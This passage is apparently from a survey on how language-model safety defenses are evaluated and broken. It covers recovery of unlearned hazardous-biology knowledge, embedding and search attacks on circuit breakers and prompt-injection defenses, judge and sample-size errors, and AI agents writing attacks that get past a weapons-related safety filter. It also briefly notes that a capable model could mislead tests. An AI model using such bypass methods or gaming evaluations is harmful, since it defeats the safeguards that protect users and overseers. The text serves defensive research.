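Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model so that no jailbreak can bring it out. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether the knowledge was gone. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, a common safety-training method, which they used to teach the model to refuse questions about it. The original model scored 64.4% on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, each with four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

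| How the evaluators tried to recover the knowledge | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the model's inner layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adding an optimized text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Cancelling one direction in each layer's activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
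| Further training on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The last row matters most because its ten examples did not contain the removed knowledge. They came from material that the unlearning was meant to preserve, such as general biology, so they can't have taught the model the answers, which must still have been in its weights. RMU's designers had already reported that further training on the removed material brought the knowledge back, but in that case the model could have relearned it.

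RMU had also seemed to resist GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose words that make a model comply. Łucki and colleagues traced this resistance to noise that RMU injects into the model's internal activations when it detects a dangerous topic. The noise disrupts GCG's usual search, just as defenses had disrupted standard attacks in many of the image cases. After Łucki and colleagues changed the loss and the position of the added text, the attack raised accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

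RMU's designers had assumed a black-box attacker. Łucki and colleagues could read and change the model's weights, so their results do not show that RMU fails under its own threat model. The results do contradict the stronger idea that unlearning deletes knowledge, which matters for models whose weights anyone can download. A high multiple-choice score does not mean that an attacker gets useful answers. With the optimized texts, the RMU model could converse again, but its answers were often wrong. NPO held up best, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by six points.

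### Why language models are harder to attack automatically

Image researchers could rely on PGD because each pixel can change by a small amount and the loss shows whether the change helped. Text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient can show which way to move an embedding, but there may be no token in that direction. Trying every possible text isn't feasible either, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

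Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, add that an attacker often has no good loss function to optimize. An image attack succeeds when the label is wrong, but a jailbreak succeeds when the answer is harmful, which has no formal definition, so researchers commonly use another language model to judge it. Automated attacks usually aim for a substitute goal, such as making the answer begin with an agreement to help, even though the rest of the answer may contain nothing dangerous. The threat model is also vague. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text has technically obtained harmful output, but has found no weakness worth fixing.

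For these reasons people still found better attacks than programs did, often through role-play or long conversations that are hard to express as an optimization problem. Defenders had no equivalent of PGD for testing their own work. Comparisons over time are also difficult, because companies update their models without saying so and a later team may not be testing the same system.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than making image classifiers robust, because a classifier has to be right about every image, while a safe model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the input. They recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness study narrower, formally defined problems. Prompt injection against AI agents is fairly close to such a problem, because a program can usually check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted,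 such as sending an email. The lack of a clear definition mainly affects jailbreaks, but the difficulty of searching through text affects both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

### Circuit breakers

One way to avoid the search problem is to let the attacker change the embeddings directly. The input is then continuous, so gradient attacks work much as they do on images, but a user could not type the result into a chat window. An early dispute about a language-model defense centered on this kind of attack.

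*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defense that interrupts a model while it is producing harmful output, instead of training it to refuse particular requests. Zou and colleagues trained the model so that its internal activations change sharply once a harmful answer begins. When they supplied the opening words of such an answer, the activations diverged from the original model's before the model had generated any text itself. One of the attacks they tested, an embedding attack, succeeded 15.7% of the time on one of their two models and 9.6% on the other.

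Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised both figures to 100%. The original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, so they replaced its optimizer with one that uses only the sign of each gradient, as PGD does. They also changed the starting text and generated several answers per attack. The first two changes alone raised the success rate considerably without extra computation. They worked in the original code and kept its scoring script, so a difference in scoring can't explain the gap.

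The result refutes the claim of robustness to embedding attacks, but it does not show whether an attacker restricted to ordinary text could do as well. Schwinn and Geisler themselves suggested using embedding attacks as a sanity check.

In a later comparison, the ranking of two defenses again depended on the attack settings. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) introduced another defense of this type and tested it with six configurations of an embedding attack. One configuration succeeded 2% of the time against circuit breakers and 20% against a rival called RepBend, while another succeeded 12% and 2% of the time. Against the new defense, no configuration succeeded more than 2% of the time. However, this is weak evidence of robustness, because both figures for circuit breakers are far below Schwinn and Geisler's 100%, so these attacks were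 weaker or the scoring was stricter.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published the broadest re-evaluation of language-model defenses up to then. They attacked twelve defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

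They blamed the original numbers largely on static prompt sets, which are fixed collections of attack texts that had worked on earlier models. Defenders often train on similar collections, so a good score may show only that the model has learned to recognize familiar attacks. Other defenders had used an optimization attack such as GCG, but they hadn't adapted it to the defense and had run it with little computing power.

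AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, shows how little a static test can reveal. It simulates an office or travel assistant that carries out a user's task while reading messages and files, some of which contain planted instructions. The benchmark's standard attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, while an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. Any defense added to that model would have had a perfect score on the static test.

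#### Four kinds of attack

In all of the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes some texts, scores how well each one worked, and uses the best to write new ones.

| Attack | How it produces new texts | What the attacker observes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Replaces tokens one at a time, guided by gradients | The whole model |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains a language model to write better attacks | Outputs, and how probable the model finds the wanted answer |
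| Search | Asks a language model to revise earlier attempts | Outputs, plus a detector's verdict and confidence score |
| People | Contest participants write and revise texts by hand | The agent's reasoning and actions |

Nasr and colleagues used the gradient attack on only one defense because they considered such attacks unreliable on text. In the search attack, a second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes or no would not have shown whether failed attempts were getting closer to success. The contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

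#### Results by type of defense

The twelve defenses fall into four groups. Three add instructions to the prompt: spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimized instruction against jailbreaks. Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters meant to detect malicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on information that the attacker supposedly doesn't have.

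The table shows the defenses that Nasr and colleagues combined with ordinary models on AgentDojo. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Tasks completed with no attack | Success of static attack | Success of search | Success of search on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
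| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defense. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless text will also block some attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the remaining resistance would last if someone tuned the filter to an acceptable rate of false alarms. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

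They also conclude that instructions in the prompt add no robustness. The Gemini results support this, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with spotlighting and 75% without it. They ran the search once per scenario and note that its results vary considerably between runs, so it would take repeated runs to tell whether spotlighting helped. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

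The retrained models did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ. It also succeeded every time against circuit breakers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, which showed that ordinary text could break the defense, a question the embedding attack had left open. Against RPO, reinforcement learning reached 98% and the gradient attack 96%.

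Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with early adversarial training on images, where models trained on a fixed set of weak attacks soon failed against new attacks. The version by Mądry and colleagues held up because it kept searching for new adversarial examples during training, but nobody can yet do that search reliably with text.

#### Defenses that depend on a secret

MELON runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarize the material the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the material must have caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can look for text that triggers the action only in the first run.

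Even without any information about MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, because some of its texts happened to have this property. With a full description of the defense, it succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy lowered the success rate by about 19 points. The 95% is the relevant figure under Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works.

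Data Sentinel gives a separate model the suspicious text and asks it to repeat a secret key. If the model fails, the text has probably diverted it from that task. The attacker had to get past this check and also make the main model do a different task, such as detecting spam instead of judging the mood of a text. Nasr and colleagues got past the check in every case, and the redirected model performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. Their attack's score included the probability that the separate model assigned to the secret key, a large advantage that an outside attacker would not normally have.

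#### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the contest participants with the search attack on 29 combinations of model, defense and task. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%, using up to 800 queries for each.

The two figures measure different things. Hundreds of people could attempt each scenario independently, and a scenario counted as a success if any one of their submissions worked. Most submissions failed. Against MELON, for instance, at most 2.4% worked on any model. The search was run only once per scenario, and several independent runs would probably have found more successes.

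It is fairer to compare the search with individual participants, but only three of them attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the search beat the other two. A skilled person and an automated search were thus about equally effective in this test, although three people are too few to generalize from. The search also missed nine scenarios that somebody could break, so its failure on a scenario was poor evidence of safety.

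#### Limits of the results

The percentages cannot be used to rank the twelve defenses, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one and followed the original paper's benchmark where they could. A 98% success rate on harmful requests and 71% on an office agent come from different attacks, tasks and scoring rules. Even on AgentDojo, the comparison covers 80 scenarios, and a different search might have favoured a different defense.

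The selection of defenses also matters. Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" systems, in which the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Planted text can't add an action to such a plan, so their attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. One of these systems is CaMeL, which several members of the team had helped design. Plan-then-execute systems complete fewer tasks, because an agent often has to read a message before it can know what to do. Testing them properly would require scenarios in which the right action depends on what the agent reads.

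## 2025–2026: scoring, baselines and sample size in language-model tests

Nasr and colleagues overturned most of the twelve published results they re-tested by searching harder for attacks. A robustness figure can be wrong even when the attack is strong, because it also depends on which requests the evaluator tests, how many answers the model gives and who judges them. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a position paper that appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined the four stages of a typical test: choosing prompts, running the attack, generating answers and judging them. They argued that noise and bias at every stage can make it impossible to compare attacks or defenses fairly.

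### Prompts and sample size

Public sets of harmful requests usually contain 100 to 500 prompts, and many researchers test only part of a set. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often without explaining how they chose them.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 requests. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n requests is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 5 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, here from about 40% to 60%. Halving its width takes four times as many requests. For 75 successes in 150, Beyer and colleagues give an interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. They calculated that key results in a 2024 paper from a leading AI developer would have been inconclusive if the tests had used only public datasets.

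The simple formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. With no successes at all, it gives an interval of zero width, as if 100 failed attacks proved that the attack never works. For *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, the evaluators used the Wilson interval instead:

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

For no successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. A rougher limit is easy to work out by hand. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so no successes in 100 attempts rules out rates above roughly 3%, and no successes in 50 rules out rates above roughly 6%. These limits apply only to the attack that was run and to requests like those in the test.

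The usual datasets may be quite different from real requests. Beyer and colleagues point out that they consist mostly of short English requests with repetitive wording, and that some of these requests ask about drugs that are legal in some countries. They also want every defense tested on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

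### Attack settings

Small differences in attack code can matter as much as they did for images. Beyer and colleagues ran several versions of GCG, the gradient attack on text, against Llama-3.1-8B. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these versions, which differed in how they formatted the conversation, which tokens they allowed and how precisely the model calculated. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, it was only 47%.

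Another error was leaving out a single space. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a chosen phrase, but Llama 2 normally produces a whitespace token first. If the attack code omits that token from the phrase, the search has to overcome the high probability the model assigns to it. This mistake reduced the attack's success rate by 28%, and it is hard to notice because the space disappears when the program prints the answer.

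Attack code can also make a model look weaker than it is. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used implementations sometimes produce token sequences that no user could type into a chat window, which is the language-model counterpart of exceeding a perturbation bound. They recommend storing every attack as ordinary text to prevent this. Training details also affect safety scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly large differences after seemingly trivial changes to how they fine-tuned a model.

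Changing the number of attempts each attack is allowed can reverse their ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that hides the request in a fictional story with one that keeps rewriting it. On the model Vicuna, rewriting was 32 points ahead when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and the story attack got one, but 50 points behind when both could collect five. The second test also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

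### One answer or a hundred

Most evaluators use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives essentially the same answer every time. Chat services normally sample among several probable tokens, and a user can ask again. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their judges counted any successes. With 100 sampled answers per request, the strictest judge in this experiment counted a success on half of the requests.

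Part of that increase may come from the judge, because judging errors accumulate over repeated attempts, as the failures of randomized image defenses do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then appear to fail on most requests. Beyer and colleagues therefore want papers to separate single-attempt attacks from many-attempt attacks, and to check the many-attempt successes by hand where possible.

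### Judges that disagree

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three models with three judges. The keyword judge counts any answer that contains none of a list of refusal phrases as a success. The second judge is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model that follows the published StrongREJECT rubric, rating how specific (s) and how convincing (c) an answer is on scales from 1 to 5:

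score = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. The table shows average success rates for three of the attacks.

| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
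| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to two judges and the worst according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains neither a refusal phrase nor harmful information. It is less clear which judge was right about the other attacks, because Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels and the judges did not always score the same answer to each request.

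Changing the judge's instructions can have a similar effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) gave one judge model twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge classified between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on the version. Most of the variation came from superficial wording, such as whether the instructions called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" or a "seasoned content safety specialist". The safest and least safe of the six tested models kept their ranks under every wording, while models in the middle often swapped ranks. Questions about copyright were by far the most sensitive, with a range of 39.6 points. Zhang did not have human labels either, so the experiment measures how much the judge's verdicts differ between versions, but not how often they are wrong.

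*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) checked judges against human labels. A language model rewrote 100 answers, half of them unsafe, in other styles without changing the content. A human annotator gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. But when the answers read like stories, HarmBench's judge missed 18 of the 50 unsafe ones (36%), up from 6 (12%). WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard 3 did slightly better. A defense that merely changes a model's style could therefore appear to lower the attack success rate.

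Deliberate tricks misled judges even more effectively. Eiras and colleagues placed harmless text before and after each unsafe answer, and WildGuard, the most accurate judge in the original test, classified all 50 answers as safe. Giving a judge more context may not help much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that their verdicts rarely changed when the context or definition of safety they were given conflicted with their built-in standard.

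### *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest human check of judges on attacked models. A team including Leo Schwinn, who had earlier re-tested circuit breakers, ran five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. The labelers rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 or more as harmful. An attempt to comply counted as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked. The team labeled 2,370 answers itself and hired labelers for the rest. It checked 90 of the hired labelers' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

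An automated StrongREJECT judge had flagged all 6,642 answers as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless.) Most of the apparent successes in this collection were therefore false alarms, even under a lenient definition of harm.

The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unmodified requests and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Adjusting the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't solve the problem. Combining judges didn't either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

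The paper's title overstates this result. Its sample leaves out every answer that StrongREJECT rated safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to judge. A judge that always matched StrongREJECT would flag every answer in the balanced sample and score 50%, however well it did on ordinary answers. The experiment shows that a second automated judge is little help in deciding which flagged answers are really harmful, but it doesn't measure how often judges miss harmful answers that StrongREJECT rated safe.

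The team corrected each success rate for false alarms by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also rated harmful. If an attack is reported to succeed on 90% of requests and the precision is 20%, the corrected rate is 18%. In one comparison, this correction moved the best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N retries a request with random changes to its letters, up to 10,000 times in this experiment, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag an answer.

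Multiplying by precision makes sense if the evaluator stops at the first flagged answer. If the evaluator collects five flagged answers to the same request, each with an independent 20% chance of being truly harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The team therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. It also offers a set of 41 requests on which judges are more accurate, averaging 70%. The error rate on this set is still high, and a test limited to easily judged requests gives little evidence about subtler kinds of harm.

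### Which part of the system refused

A jailbreak's success rate has to be compared with the success rate of the same requests without it. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, GCG succeeded on 34% of requests to Vicuna according to the rubric judge, but the same requests succeeded 24% of the time with no attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) makes this comparison by sending every request to the model both unchanged and under attack.

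A defense needs a baseline too, because the model behind it may refuse on its own. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a team led by Haoyu Zhang, counted who produced each refusal. They placed WildGuard, this time as a guard, in front of two models that accept both text and images. If WildGuard flags a request, the system returns a fixed refusal message and the model never sees the request. Any other refusal comes from the model. The guard's share of the refusals is

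share = guard refusals / (guard refusals + model refusals)

Most of the attacks disguised a harmful request as a programming task or a problem in formal logic. The result depended on which text the evaluators gave the guard.

| What the guard read | Guard refusals per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guard's share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the attack in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% | – |
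| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 25–48% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% | 1% |

WildGuard can't read images, so an attacker can reduce the share of attacks it catches to zero by putting the request in a picture. The 99% figure could not occur in real use, because a guard would have to decode the disguise before it could read the plain request. Without a guard, the disguised attacks succeeded 39% to 60% of the time. WildGuard therefore lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points under realistic conditions and by 38 to 59 points when it could read the plain request.

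The mistake is easy to make because, in the reference code that Zhang and colleagues examined, each test example has a single field for the prompt, so the program can't distinguish what the attacker sent from the original request. They found similar gaps in other released code, but no other published result that was wrong because of them. In their own tests of another defense, ECSO, the largest apparent benefit fell from 63 points to 3 when they used the disguised text.

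They had predicted that ECSO did better because its harm check could read the plain request. Further tests showed that the check made no difference. Most of the effect came from a later step, in which ECSO writes a new answer. When that step used the plain request, the model received an ordinary harmful question instead of the disguised attack, and refused it.

To measure how much harm a guard prevents, an evaluator has to run the same attack with and without it, because the guard's share does not measure this. When Zhang and colleagues put plainly written harmful requests in images, 60% succeeded against the unguarded model Pixtral. With two text-only guards, 59% and 61% succeeded, and with a guard that reads images, 2% did. Harmless requests also matter, because the configuration with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused 74–100% of comparable harmless requests.

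### Two teams audit their own code

Two more 2026 papers, by largely the same researchers, report errors in their own tests. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards against eleven kinds of disguised request. Before submitting the paper, the researchers compared every attack and defense with its published description and found that four attack encoders and two baseline defenses did not match. They corrected all six and repeated 76 test runs of 100 requests each.

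Of the 36 comparisons affected, 35 showed no statistically significant change. Two conclusions changed in strength. The benefit of the paper's preprocessor, which restates disguised requests in plain language for the guard, was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. On one model, the drop in Llama Guard 3's effectiveness with the preprocessor became significant. With only 100 requests per run, changes of several points could have gone unnoticed, so the result supports the paper's main conclusions better than its exact figures.

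The audit also found that both baseline defenses had received the plain request, the same error that Zhang and colleagues describe in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. The first 100 harmless test requests came from a file sorted by topic and covered only two of ten categories, so the team repeated those tests with a balanced set. The model that translated harmful requests into classical Chinese had refused 26 of 100, and the team had sent its refusals to the target as attacks. The team left this error in to keep earlier and later runs comparable, and calculated that it changed the combined results by at most six points.

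In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, the faulty part was a repeated attack. The team wanted to know how often an attacker succeeds in N tries. With M stored answers to a request, k of them harmful, the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one harmful answer is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two harmful answers among 100, an attacker who gets ten tries succeeds 19% of the time. This requires the stored answers to come from separate attempts. The team's attack always produced the same text for a given request, and the target model used greedy decoding with a fixed random seed. Its 100 tries were therefore one attempt repeated 100 times, apart from tiny numerical differences.

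Each stored answer looked normal, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. The team switched to random sampling and repeated the experiment. They also proposed a check that divides the number of different answers to each request by the number of tries. After the repair, the typical value was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value doesn't always indicate an error, since a guard that blocks every attempt returns the same message each time.

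The repaired experiment also shows why an average over attempts can mislead. On one model, a defense called SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts, but for 12 of the 100 requests, at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. A separate guard stopped only 95.6% of attempts but failed on fewer requests, 10 of the 100. The guard's average was lower because it failed many more times per affected request.

### Paired comparisons

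When two defenses are tested on the same requests, comparing them request by request is usually more precise than comparing their totals. In *Blind, Not Weak*, for example, the number of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell from 45 to 28 out of 100 when the team reworded the preprocessor's instructions.

| | Attack succeeds, new wording | Attack fails, new wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
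| Attack succeeds, old wording | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Attack fails, old wording | 3 | 52 | 55 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Both wordings were tested on the same requests, so the 95% interval for the 17-point difference runs from about 8 to 26 points. With separate sets of requests, it would run from about 4 to 30. McNemar's test uses only the 23 requests on which the outcomes differed, which split 20 to 3. If the wordings were equally good, each of these requests would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tests. An unpaired test gives a probability of about 1 in 80. However, refusals of harmless requests rose from 63.5% to 78.5% with the new wording.

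Pairing helps most when the two defenses give the same outcome on most requests. *Breaking the Assumptions* acknowledges that its tests are unpaired. Making many comparisons also requires a stricter threshold, because 20 tests at the usual 5% level produce one false positive on average when there is no real difference. *Blind, Not Weak* divides the 5% threshold by 20, a method called the Bonferroni correction.

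None of these calculations accounts for variation between runs. When the same team repeated its main experiment twice with identical settings, individual results changed by up to 10 points, even with greedy decoding. A difference of less than 10 points between results from separate runs may therefore not be real.

### When a small test is enough

Beyer and colleagues ask for larger shared datasets, fixed subsets for those who can't run a full test, and complete documentation of settings. They want attacks compared at equal effort or equal success, and answers sampled as they would be in normal use. They also recommend scoring with several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense.

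They also present the opposing case. Attacks on language models are expensive, and larger datasets would exclude researchers with small budgets. For one general-knowledge benchmark, results on 100 carefully chosen questions predicted the score on more than 15,000. Language is too ambiguous for any judge to be perfect, and image generation advanced quickly even though its measures of quality were widely criticized. Some researchers might also do better to study a model's internals, since a capable model could adapt its answers to mislead a test.

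The sample size a test needs depends on the claim. Suppose a defense is claimed to stop nearly all attacks, and a new attack succeeds on 48 of 50 requests. The Wilson interval for the attack's success rate runs from 87% to 99%, so fifty requests are plenty to refute the claim, provided someone has read the answers to confirm the successes. Ranking two defenses that are five percentage points apart takes many hundreds of requests, or fewer if the comparison is paired and the outcomes seldom differ. Showing that an attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

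## 2025–2026: automated attackers and the cost of an attack

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if the attacker tried only a few inputs or put little effort into building the attack. A strong adaptive attack used to take an expert from half an hour to several days per defense, and many defenders skipped it. AI agents (language models that write and run code on their own) can now do part of this work for a few dollars. Researchers disagree about how much effort a defense must withstand to count as robust.

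### Agents against published image defenses

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that scores agents on breaking published image defenses. They searched about 612,000 papers and selected 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of that code would not run even after a few hours of repairs, usually because it needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The remaining 46 papers yielded 51 working implementations. For comparison, they added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which contain known defenses rewritten as short, clean programs.

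For each defense, the agent gets the code, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within that bound. The evaluators then measure the defense's robust accuracy on them. If every image is returned unchanged, the defenses average 85.8% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the whole range of results, but they also count how many defenses fall below half of their clean accuracy.

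This count measures how much damage an attack does, not whether it refutes a published claim. If a paper reported 70% robust accuracy for a defense with 90% clean accuracy and an agent reduced that to 50%, the claim would be false but the agent would get no credit. Some defenses may also be too robust for any attack to push below half, so a perfect score may be impossible.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that worked in four steps, much as a human expert would. The table shows how many defenses the agent got through at each step with each of two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

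| Step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 15 of 51 | 31 of 51 |
| Make it differentiable | 12 of 51 | 22 of 51 |
| Attack it with one gradient step | 8 of 51 | 13 of 51 |
| Attack it with PGD | 6 of 51 | 11 of 51 |
| Exercises broken | 18 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The newer model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. The older model broke more of the exercises, 75%, but far fewer of the real defenses (the paper reports six in one place and nine in another). Success on tidy exercises was therefore a poor predictor of success on research code.

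Many failures were ordinary software problems. Some defenses alter the image with complicated Python code that is hard to rewrite so that gradients can pass through it. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. Other failures came from gradient masking, which the agents never repaired correctly. One agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which gives an attack no useful direction. Agents did little better when their instructions included the published attack on the defense.

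These scores date from March 2025, and a paper updated in June 2026 still cites them as the benchmark's results. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. Even in 2025, an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense in model fees, so defenders have little reason not to try an agent on their own work. But if the agent fails because of an old library, its failure is not evidence that the defense is robust.

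### Agents that write new attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026), which cites those scores, had agents develop general attack methods for language models. The agents wrote programs that search for attack texts using a model's gradients, as GCG does, rather than writing jailbreaks themselves. The attacker therefore needs white-box access.

The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published attack methods, their scores, and a program for testing new ones. In each round, it used the earlier results to write a new method, then tested it. It could repeat this about 100 times without human help. Every method got the same amount of computation, so a new one could not score higher just by running longer. The researchers then compared the methods on targets the agent had not seen.

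One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether messages are safe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method got 47.5% of these past the filter, while the best new methods from two independent runs got 75% and 80% through.

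With 40 requests, the 95% interval is about 33% to 63% for the existing method and 65% to 90% for the better of the new ones. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers used the same 40 requests to choose the best of about 100 methods in each run.

In another experiment, the agent developed methods for making three small models produce random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used these methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model trained to resist prompt injection. On 50 new instructions, the agent's best methods made the model output a chosen word every time, while the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time after automated tuning. The agent had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. Still, making a model print one word is easier than making it carry out a harmful series of actions.

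#### Access to earlier methods

The agents depended heavily on earlier human research. The researchers measured progress with a loss that falls as the attacked model becomes more likely to produce the target text. Claude reached a loss of 0.12 when it had all 33 methods and 2.12 when it started with only GCG. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. Both agents had internet access throughout, and Claude used it to find one of the missing methods.

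Most of the improvement came from combining published ideas and tuning their settings. *Claudini* reports few new ideas, and those were mainly ways to restart a stuck search. An agent may therefore be much worse at testing a new kind of defense, where it has few earlier attacks to build on.

#### Agents that broke the rules

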